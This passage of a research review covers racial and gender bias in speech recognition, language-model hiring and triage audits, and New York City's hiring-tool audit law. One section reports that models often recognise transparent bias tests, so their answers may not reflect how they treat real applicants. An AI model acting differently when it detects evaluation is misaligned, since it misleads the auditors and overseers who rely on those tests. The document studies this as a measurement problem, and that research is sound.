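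Whisper large-v3 comes closest to parity between Black and white speakers, partly because it does unusually badly for white speakers. Its error rate for them is nearly three times its rate for Asian speakers, whereas Qwen3-ASR 1.7B has equally low error rates for white and Asian speakers. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B also has the lowest error rate for Black speakers, despite its wide relative gap, so a Black customer would get better transcripts from it than from Whisper on recordings like these.

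### Has the gap narrowed?

The gap in error rates between Black and white speakers is smaller in percentage points in most of the newer results. It averaged 16 points in the 2020 interviews and 10 on the identical phrases, while eight of the nine models tested in 2026 have gaps of about 8 points or less. The ratio of the two error rates has not clearly improved. It was about 2 in 2020 and is 2.4 to 3.7 for the three most accurate of the newer models, because their errors have fallen by a larger proportion for white speakers.

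Neither comparison shows how any commercial service has changed, because the newer tests used different systems and easier recordings. Koenecke and colleagues published their data and code, so anyone who buys API access could repeat the 2020 test. They would also need some new recordings, in case the companies have since trained on the published ones.

Recent tests of named commercial systems compare groups other than Black and white speakers. *AHELM* (2025) found no significant difference between men and women for OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested how well OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live answered spoken questions. The OpenAI model got 6.2% wrong when the speaker had a general American accent and 11.9% wrong when the speaker had a Mandarin accent. The Google model got 5.4% and 10.2% wrong. The paper's published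 comparison has no separate group for Black Americans. Accent can also affect how models rate the speakers themselves. In *Accent bias*, Schlosser (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI models scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script.

The evidence on accents gives little reason to expect the gap to close without deliberate effort. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released from 2021 to 2025, including Google's Chirp 3, on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared performance on a standard American or British accent and on the worst-served accent. The difference shrank significantly over time in only two sets. But with just 16 systems, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement, and it didn't test African-American English.

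### Invented text

Speech recognition systems sometimes write whole sentences that nobody said. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues studied this in *Careless Whisper* (2024), using Whisper's transcripts of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. According to a summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), Whisper invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of more than 13,000 clips, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. In one example from *Careless Whisper*, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he "killed a number of people".

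Passages that a speech recognition system invents barely raise its average word error rate. If clips average 20 words and the system adds ten invented words to one clip in 100, the rate rises by only half a percentage point. An audit therefore needs to count invented passages separately.

Long pauses make invented text more likely, which puts people with aphasia at greater risk. Whisper also invents text when there is no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) found that Whisper large-v3 did so on 87% of non-speech recordings. Adjusting the model's internal activations reduced this to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

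Speech recognition errors also vary by accent. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 inserted 9.6 words for every 100 spoken with an Indian accent, compared with about 1 for US accents. Many of these were repeated phrases, but some changed the meaning, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". The models built on large language models inserted no more than about 3 per 100 on the same recordings.

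There is much less evidence on whether invented text affects Black speakers more than white speakers. Whisper large-v3's overall error rates are similar for the two groups, which suggests no large difference in invented text on short, clear recordings of people reading. Conversations contain more pauses, so a test for racial differences in invented text would need to use recorded conversations.

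## Language models that judge people, tested by changing names

A job application has no correct score, so auditors who test language models as judges of people send the same application under different names and compare the answers. Some of these correspondence audits found that models favour women and ethnic minorities, and others found that models penalise them, occasionally with the same model. In September 2026, two researchers who tried to explain the conflict found no demographic difference that remained significant after statistical correction, but the order in which they listed the candidates did affect the rankings.

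### From posted résumés to prompts

In the best-known correspondence audit of human employers, reported in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under distinctively white or Black names. About 6.5% of the résumés with Black names led to a callback, and the rate for white names was about 3.2 percentage points higher, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). In a 2022 experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, the gap was 1.6 points.

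Language models are easier to test than employers. A recruiter who gets the same résumé under two names may become suspicious, but a model that sees each version in a separate session can't compare them. The tester can therefore try dozens of names while keeping every other word the same, and can ask the model to rate one applicant, make a yes-or-no decision, rank several applicants, or suggest a figure such as a starting salary.

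Most of these audits test general-purpose models with a short prompt, not the hiring products that employers buy. They change the name of the person being judged, not the user's name. OpenAI has studied the effect of the user's name separately.

### One audit, from prompt to result

Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The researchers prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

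OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In the other 1,396, it chose only the candidate with the white name 953 times and only the one with the Black name 443 times. The gap in callback rates is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

A split this uneven would almost never happen by chance. The four pairs for each job are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole advertisements, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 2.4 points.

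Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap between Black and white names. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most of the newer models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that after 2023 developers changed how they train models to behave, first overshooting and then moving closer to neutrality. But the test included only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it can't show how models of that period behaved in general.

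### Audits that disagree

Another 2023 model gave the opposite result. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tested the company's Claude 2.0 model on 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. The model was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and less likely for people over 60.

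Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, also found that models favoured women and minorities, this time using real applications. They obtained the files of 801 people who had applied to teach in a Texas school district, including résumés and transcripts of recorded interview answers. They made eight versions of each file, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and other clues. Eight models rated each version from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones.

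To check whether the model was responding to the district's diverse population, the researchers replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. They ran this check on GPT-3.5, which showed the same pattern. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the cause may be training meant to correct bias.

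Other audits found penalties. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 résumés from 0 to 100. They assembled each résumé at random from real work histories, degrees and skills, rather than using matched pairs, so that the groups had similar qualifications on average. Black women scored 0.38 points higher than white men, white women scored 0.22 points higher, and Black men scored 0.30 points lower. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, which was about 35% of applicants, Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower than white men's, and Black women's 1.7 points higher. An audit that compared only Black and white applicants would have missed most of this, because Black men's lower scores and Black women's higher scores largely cancel out.

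The researchers later extended the test to four more models. All five favoured women and most penalised Black men, according to the researchers' VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) examined résumé search, where a model picks out the résumés that best fit a job, and found Black men at a disadvantage in up to 100% of cases.

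In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked models for advice instead of hiring ratings, for example how much to offer a named person for a used bicycle or as a starting salary. They combined 42 prompts with 40 names and ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 168,000 answers from GPT-4. White men's names tended to get the best outcomes and Black women's the worst, and the other models they tested gave similar results. In most scenarios the gap disappeared when the prompt included a relevant number, such as the bicycle's estimated value. Names may therefore matter more when the prompt contains little other relevant information.

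These audits used different models, but four of them included GPT-3.5.

| Audit | What GPT-3.5 received | What it had to give | Result for women | Result for Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real teaching applications | A rating from 1 to 5 | Favoured | Favoured |
| An and colleagues | Randomly assembled résumés | A score from 0 to 100 | Favoured | Women favoured, men penalised |
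| Salinas and colleagues | Requests for advice about a named person | A price, salary or chance of success | Mostly penalised | Mostly penalised |
| Gao and colleagues | Short profiles for entry-level jobs | Yes or no | Penalised | Penalised |

OpenAI offered several versions of GPT-3.5, which might explain some of the disagreement. But the materials and questions also differed, so the published results can't show which difference mattered.

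### Names, stated race and dialect

The way an audit signals race can also change its result. Tamkin and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 with the person's race and gender stated outright, and again with only a name. The bias in favour of minorities was much smaller with names, and for Black people it was no longer statistically significant.

Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models expressed positive attitudes about African Americans when race was mentioned explicitly, but associated highly negative traits with them when only dialect signalled race. Lukk (2026) notes in *FairFund-Bench* that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, appeared to widen this difference. Such training may teach a model to describe a group favourably without changing how it responds to the group's dialect.

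A name-swap audit can miss prejudice against a dialect. In the teaching applications that Gaebler and colleagues used, the interview transcripts kept the applicants' own way of speaking. If a model marked down answers in African-American English, it would do so under all eight names, and comparing the names would not reveal the bias. Testing for it requires two versions of each answer, one in each dialect. The results are harder to interpret than those of a name swap, because the two versions use different words and may also differ in formality.

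In an experiment with 14.8 million prompts, Young and Matthews (2026), *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found that using a different cue for the same group changed both the size and the direction of the measured bias. Results from tests that use names may therefore not apply to applicants whose race a model infers from an accent, a photograph or a student society.

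### Lukk's explanation: the format of the question

Martin Lukk, a researcher at the University of Toronto, proposed that the audits' results differ because the audits use different kinds of question. To test this, Lukk wrote 600 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, and gave them to 14 models in several formats. Only the applicant's name signalled race and gender.

When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Black applicants 0.09 points more than white applicants, Hispanic applicants 0.06 more and Asian applicants 0.05 more. When they ranked appeals side by side, Asian applicants placed 0.067 positions lower than white applicants. Hispanic applicants placed 0.044 positions lower, though that gap could be due to chance, and Black applicants did about as well as white applicants. These effects are small, but the gap between Asian and white applicants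 reversed when the format changed.

Rozado (2026) describes an earlier study that found a similar contrast for gender. When models chose between a man and a woman with matched qualifications, they picked the woman more often, but they assessed men and women more equally when they saw one résumé at a time.

Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among several applicants. When the appeals were identical except for names that signalled different races, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When the appeals also described different situations, it split the money equally only 2% of the time. The average gap between white applicants and each other racial group also rose, from $36 to $121.

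Part of that increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap, ignoring its direction. Random variation between different appeals therefore raises the average, while a model that splits the money equally has a gap of exactly zero. The reason for the hardship mattered much more than the name. People who had lost income through no fault of their own received $469 more on average than people whose own choices had caused their hardship.

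### Testing the explanation with 40,726 requests

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage, where a biased decision could do more harm and regulators pay more attention. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and two that anyone can download, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. For each field, they combined 12 nameless applications with 40 names, five for each of two genders in each of four racial groups.

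The models rated each application, made a yes-or-no decision on it and ranked sets of four. Some sets contained one application under four names, which makes the purpose of the test obvious. Others were disguised rankings, in which the four applications differed in quality as well as name. The tester can't tell from a single disguised ranking whether name or quality decided the order, so the tester has to rotate the names across the applications, as in this simplified example.

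| | Strongest application | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| Ranking 2 | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic |
| Ranking 3 | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
| Ranking 4 | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White |

Each group gets each application once over the four rankings, so every group should have the same average rank if names have no effect. Vohra and Ravikiran also balanced the order of the list so that each group came first equally often.

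Before collecting any data, the researchers planned 36 comparisons: Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men, in each combination of three fields and three formats. With that many comparisons, about two would look significant at the usual 5% level even if names made no difference, so the researchers applied a correction that requires stronger evidence. None of the 36 differences was significant after the correction. The main test, also chosen in advance, was whether the result for Black job applicants reversed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17.

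Planning comparisons in advance matters because a determined search for disparities will nearly always find some. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for disparities and let their software rewrite a scenario up to three times if the first version showed none. They collected 506 everyday decisions in which GPT-5.4 chose differently when playing people of different races, genders or political views. Their method is good at finding problems to investigate but, as they acknowledge, can't show how common those problems are.

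### How much the null result rules out

A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by adding a gap of known size to the triage rankings and running their usual analysis to see whether it recovered the gap.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
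| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected planted disparities of 0.25 or more. The two smaller disparities were about the size of the effects in dispute. Their estimates were close to the planted values, but the intervals included zero, so an auditor who didn't know a gap had been planted could not have been sure there was one.

Equivalence bounds provide stronger evidence. The auditor chooses the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin, and checks whether the data rule out a difference that large. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins of 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings from Lukk's results. In hiring, the data ruled out a rating difference of more than 0.084 points between Black and white names, just inside the rating margin.

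The original hiring rankings were too few to meet the other margin, so the researchers ran 600 more sets of four on each model, which lowered the bound to 0.052 positions. They disclose that they decided to add these after seeing the first result, which makes this evidence somewhat weaker than a test planned from the start. The rankings could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.13 positions or more in lending and 0.23 or more in triage, so a penalty as large as Lukk's could still exist in either.

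The ranking bound also applies to Black applicants, but the clearest ranking penalty in Lukk's results was for Asian applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran found no sign of a reversal between rating and ranking for Asian applicants, but the interval is wide, from −0.29 to 0.24 standard deviations. Their study is therefore better evidence against a general reversal than against a small penalty for one group.

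The ratings leaned slightly towards Black names, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, about half of what Lukk found. In a single comparison, a gap as clear as the one in lending would arise by chance roughly once in 400 tries. That isn't strong enough evidence when it is one of 36 comparisons, but a small advantage for Black names is still quite plausible. The advantage may shrink if the model reasons before it answers. When the researchers turned reasoning on for two models, the hiring advantage fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

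Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models. The estimates were in the same directions as Lukk's, but neither was statistically significant. Vohra and Ravikiran suspect that something about the appeals produces the reversal, but say they haven't established what. Another possible reason is that their prompts allowed tied ranks, while Lukk asked for an order. Forcing a model to order applications it would otherwise rate equally may reveal preferences that a tie would hide.

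### Models that identify the test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, its answers may not show how it behaves in use. Vohra and Ravikiran measured this awareness by showing each model one of its own earlier requests in a new session and asking what the request was for. The model answered either in its own words or by choosing from a list of purposes that included a test for bias.

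| What differed among the four applications | All four tied | Called a bias test, own words | Called a bias test, from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the name, one from each racial group | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| A hobby or neighbourhood, with names from one group | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Quality and racial group (disguised) | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Quality, with names from one group | 0% | 5% | 74% |

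When the models answered in their own words, they identified 89% of the transparent tests and only 2% of the disguised ones. The answers they chose from the list are much less informative, because they picked "bias test" about as often when every name came from the same group. Including that option apparently suggested the idea to them.

A perfect score on a transparent test is therefore weak evidence about bias. The models tied all four applications whenever the content was the same, whether the applicants differed in race or in a hobby. They were also equally likely to call either kind of set a bias test. The experiment can't show whether they tied the applications because they had identified a test or because the instructions allowed ties and the applications were identical. Lukk makes a similar point about splitting money equally, which is also the right answer when appeals differ only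 in a name. Either way, the result doesn't predict how a model will treat real applicants, who always differ in more than their names.

Evaluation awareness is probably less of a problem when the model sees one application at a time. In open-ended answers, no model described a single application as a bias test, though some chose that description from a list. The method records how a model describes a request after answering it, and that description may not reflect what influenced the answer. The researchers sorted the open-ended answers with a keyword rule that nobody has independently checked.

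### The advantage of being listed first

In the disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18), equivalent to moving up one place in about one ranking out of nine. This effect is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The difference between the two is uncertain, so Vohra and Ravikiran conclude only that the position effect is comparable to or larger than any demographic effect they found. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, in which Rozado discusses gender, also found order effects.

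An auditor can cancel out the effect of position by rotating the order. Without rotation, the effect could easily look like racial bias. It could even cause a real disparity once the model is in use. If an employer's software lists applicants alphabetically, any ethnic group whose surnames tend to come early in the alphabet would benefit, even though the model didn't use race.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a bias that did not exist. Under one rewording of the rating instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white ones, but this was because the researchers had mistakenly put Black names on weaker applications more often. When they compared the same applications under both sets of names, the effect of the wording fell to −0.01. Anyone who tests a subset of a balanced audit should check that the subset is balanced too.

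The researchers list several other limits:

- names are only a weak signal of race;
- the 12 applications in each field were invented, and a real applicant pool is far more varied;
- five models don't represent all models;
- the study doesn't certify that any product in use is fair.

### The same test in pain management

In November 2026, Young and Matthews ran a similar audit in medicine, where US studies have repeatedly found that doctors undertreat pain in Black and Hispanic patients. They gave 17 models, some tested at several settings, 50 cases written by clinicians and six they wrote themselves. Each case appeared with eight patient identities, a man and a woman from each of four racial groups. The prompt either stated race and sex or gave only a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to prescribe an opioid, a type of strong painkiller.

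None of the 1,386 comparisons with white men remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant under a looser correction applied within each model. All six favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated the patient's race, which fits Tamkin and colleagues' finding that stated race has a stronger effect than names.

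The pain ratings are strong evidence because 237 of 238 differences on the clinicians' cases were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. The opioid results are less certain because, in 9 of 238 comparisons, the researchers could not rule out a difference of ten percentage points or more in how often the model offered an opioid.

The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's identity did. Depending on the model and its settings, 6% to 93% of answers gave a white man the high dose. A model could therefore make the same recommendations for every group and still recommend poor care for all of them.

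The study also shows why an audit needs several names per group. One model, Gemma 3 12B, rated the other patients' pain 0.13 points higher on average than it rated the pain of Greg Baker, a white man. When the comparison was with Todd Walsh, another white man, the difference was only 0.01 points. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the audit, the results would have suggested a small bias against white men that was mostly a response to one name.

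An early version of the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models tested on it copied that number every time. A model that copies its answer from the prompt will look fair even if it is biased, because the copied number can't differ between groups, so the researchers removed the rating. Copying may also explain why adding a relevant number to the prompt removed most of the gaps that Salinas and colleagues found.

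### Auditing with fewer queries

Rotating names, testing several formats and repeating each request can take tens of thousands of queries. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, describe a way to choose the most informative ones. Their method measures unequal accuracy, so it needs a large set of texts with known right answers and group labels. For each group, it estimates how often the service scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a hateful comment, above a randomly chosen negative one. The bias measure is the difference between two groups' figures, and the method estimates it in four steps:

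1. Send the service a small sample that covers both groups.
2. Train two small language models to imitate its answers so far. Push one to make the gap between groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between them.
3. Find the texts on which the two imitations disagree most, and send those to the service.
4. Retrain and repeat until the two estimates are close enough.

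Hartmann and colleagues first tried the method on a hate speech classifier that they had deliberately made biased. The method needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which had to match biographies to professions, it needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. The method thus reduced the number of queries about fivefold on the commercial model, compared with 41-fold on the deliberately biased one. The gap in the GPT-4.1 mini test was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could hide much of it.

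The method doesn't apply directly to name-swap audits, which have no right answers to compare with. Cost is also a smaller obstacle for these tests when the prompts are short. Young and Matthews paid less than $15 for about 37,000 answers from commercial providers. Choosing queries carefully should matter more when each application is long, the company limits the number of requests per customer, or an auditor must repeat the test after every update.

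## Hiring tools and the audits the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers report how their hiring tools treated real applicants, rather than the invented ones used in name-swapping audits. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, and *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Few employers have published such an audit. The law also lets auditors pool results across jobs, which can hide racial gaps. In a Stanford-led study from 2026, one vendor's tool met the usual US standard overall but fell short of it for Black applicants in about one job in ten.

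### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that scores, ranks, labels or recommends job applicants or employees up for promotion, if the job is tied to an office in the city. The city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that bases 40% of a decision on a tool's score and 60% on a recruiter's reading of the résumé would normally fall outside the law.

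The duty falls on the employer or employment agency, not on the company that sells the tool, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A vendor can commission an audit for its customers to share, but each customer must make sure that an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must then publish on its website:

- the date of the audit and the source of its data;
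- the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two;
- the number of people whose sex or race was unknown;
- the date when it began using the tool.

The employer must give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, but it doesn't have to offer them another way to apply. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

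### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women.

Under the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. The women's ratio of 0.8 just meets the rule. If the tool had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78.

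The four-fifths rule ignores sample size. If a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women, the ratio would be 0.78, which fails the rule, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. If it selected 500 of 1,000 men and 410 of 1,000 women, the ratio would be 0.82, which meets the rule, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that courts have accepted the need for other statistical tests, and that meeting the rule does not clear an employer.

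The ratio is especially unstable for small groups. In a sample audit in DCWP's rule, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that, like this one, makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids noisy figures but can leave the smallest groups without a ratio.

Local Law 144 requires only disclosure and sets no passing score. DCWP says the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The employer might still break federal, state or city laws against discrimination, which determine when a gap is illegal.

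When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the audit compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Employers may apply a much higher cutoff. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 consists of 15 men and 5 women. In the audit, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would be 1. If the employer interviewed only the top 20, the ratio of their interview rates would be 0.33.

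### Few published audits, with many gaps

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe spending hundreds of hours searching for audits published up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

The other companies did not necessarily break the law. Some may not hire in New York City, and employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their hiring decisions enough for the law to apply. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that has posted no audit is breaking the law or is exempt, which is the problem that gives *Null Compliance* its title.

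Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone, so all of them involved race. The 53% is partly due to the number of ratios in each audit, since an audit with more ratios is more likely to include a low one. *Null Compliance* reports that 96% of 386 individual ratios were above 0.8. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being low, an audit with 20 ratios would contain at least one low ratio about 56% of the time.

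Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had far more applicants with missing information than without. Suppose a tool selected 50 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, and another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all of the second group were Black, the true selection rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, depending on how many of them the tool selected.

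Gerchick and colleagues made this extreme assumption for each group in turn and found that 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure was 28%. DCWP doesn't allow auditors to fill in the missing data by inferring people's race or sex.

Auditors may use test data if an employer has too few real records, and they did so in 16% of the reports. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so their ratios did not measure how the tool treats applicants.

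### Enforcement by complaint

DCWP mostly waits for complaints. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. The staff also found at least 17 potential violations in the published audits of 32 companies, where DCWP had found one problem.

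DCWP agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt for a consulting firm that sells bias audits. The department refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a department that seldom looks for violations is unlikely to find such evidence.

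Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP now has a larger budget, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. DLA Piper puts the maximum fine at $1,500 per violation per day.

### Four million applications to one vendor

The published audits contain only totals, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses individual records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research.

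Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each customer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database, based on how they played. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the study counted a score of at least 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the tool recommended 58% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues think employers usually rejected the rest, because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications.

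The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact on a group only if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They corrected for testing many positions and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
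| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

pymetrics had tried to prevent this. It aimed to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers whom it funded had confirmed that seven of its models were constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. The games did not openly include demographic information either. A check during development therefore did not guarantee similar results for the people who later applied. One possible reason is that those applicants differed from the people in the training data.

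The study doesn't establish that any employer broke the law, because adverse impact can be legal if the selection method serves a genuine business need. The study had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs. Only 40% of applicants stated their race. The results may not apply to tools that read résumés.

Among people in the records who applied to ten positions, the tool rejected 4% from all ten, more than if its decisions had been independent. No audit of a single employer could detect this problem. In the 2022 experiment with fictitious applications to large US companies, by contrast, the share of applicants whom every employer rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce.

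### How pooling hides a gap

A ratio pooled across jobs can look acceptable because a group's higher selection rate in one job offsets its lower rate in another. In this invented example, 200 white and 200 Black people apply for each of two jobs.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio, Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 100 (50%) | 120 (60%) | 1.00 |
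| Finance job | 120 (60%) | 90 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs pooled | 220 (55%) | 210 (52.5%) | 0.95 |

The tool meets the four-fifths rule overall and for the warehouse job, where the white applicants' ratio is 0.83, but it fails for the finance job. Its higher selection rate for Black applicants in the warehouse doesn't help a Black applicant it rejects for the finance job. Pooling results from two employers can hide a failure in the same way.

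Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, gave a similar example in an interview in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) and called it "roughly the pattern we found". The averages look balanced in Bana's example, but in the real data Black applicants' pooled rate was still 5.8 points lower than white applicants'. Pooling made the gap look small enough to meet the four-fifths rule.

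Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of both white and Black applicants for the warehouse job and 40% of both for the finance job. If 300 white and 100 Black people apply for the warehouse job, and 100 white and 300 Black people apply for the finance job, the pooled rates are 70% for white applicants and 50% for Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is then 0.71, although the tool recommended both groups at the same rate for each job.

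Local Law 144 permits audits that pool data from several employers, as DCWP's sample audit does, and the department says the employers need not have hired for the same type of position. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Readers often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others for tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same analysis.

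Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact for each position, as federal guidelines do. This leaves fewer people in each comparison, so a small employer's results may be too noisy to interpret. An auditor could publish pooled results for such employers alongside separate results for every position with enough applicants.

### Duties to test before release

Three laws that apply to hiring tools differ in who must test and when.

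| | Who is responsible | Bias test before use | Outside auditor | Limit on gaps between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employer or employment agency | Required, then repeated every year | Required | None |
| EU AI Act | Mainly the developer | Required before sale | Not required for hiring tools | No fixed limit |
| US Title VII | Employer, and possibly the vendor | Not required | Not required | Four-fifths rule as a guide |

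Local Law 144 requires an audit before an employer uses a tool, but not before a vendor sells it. The audit normally relies on records of real applicants, so some employer must already have used the tool. The first employer to use it can rely on test data, but DCWP sets no standards for that data.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. As passed in 2024, it requires the developer of a high-risk system to:

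- test it before it goes on the market, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance;
- use data that is relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will assess;
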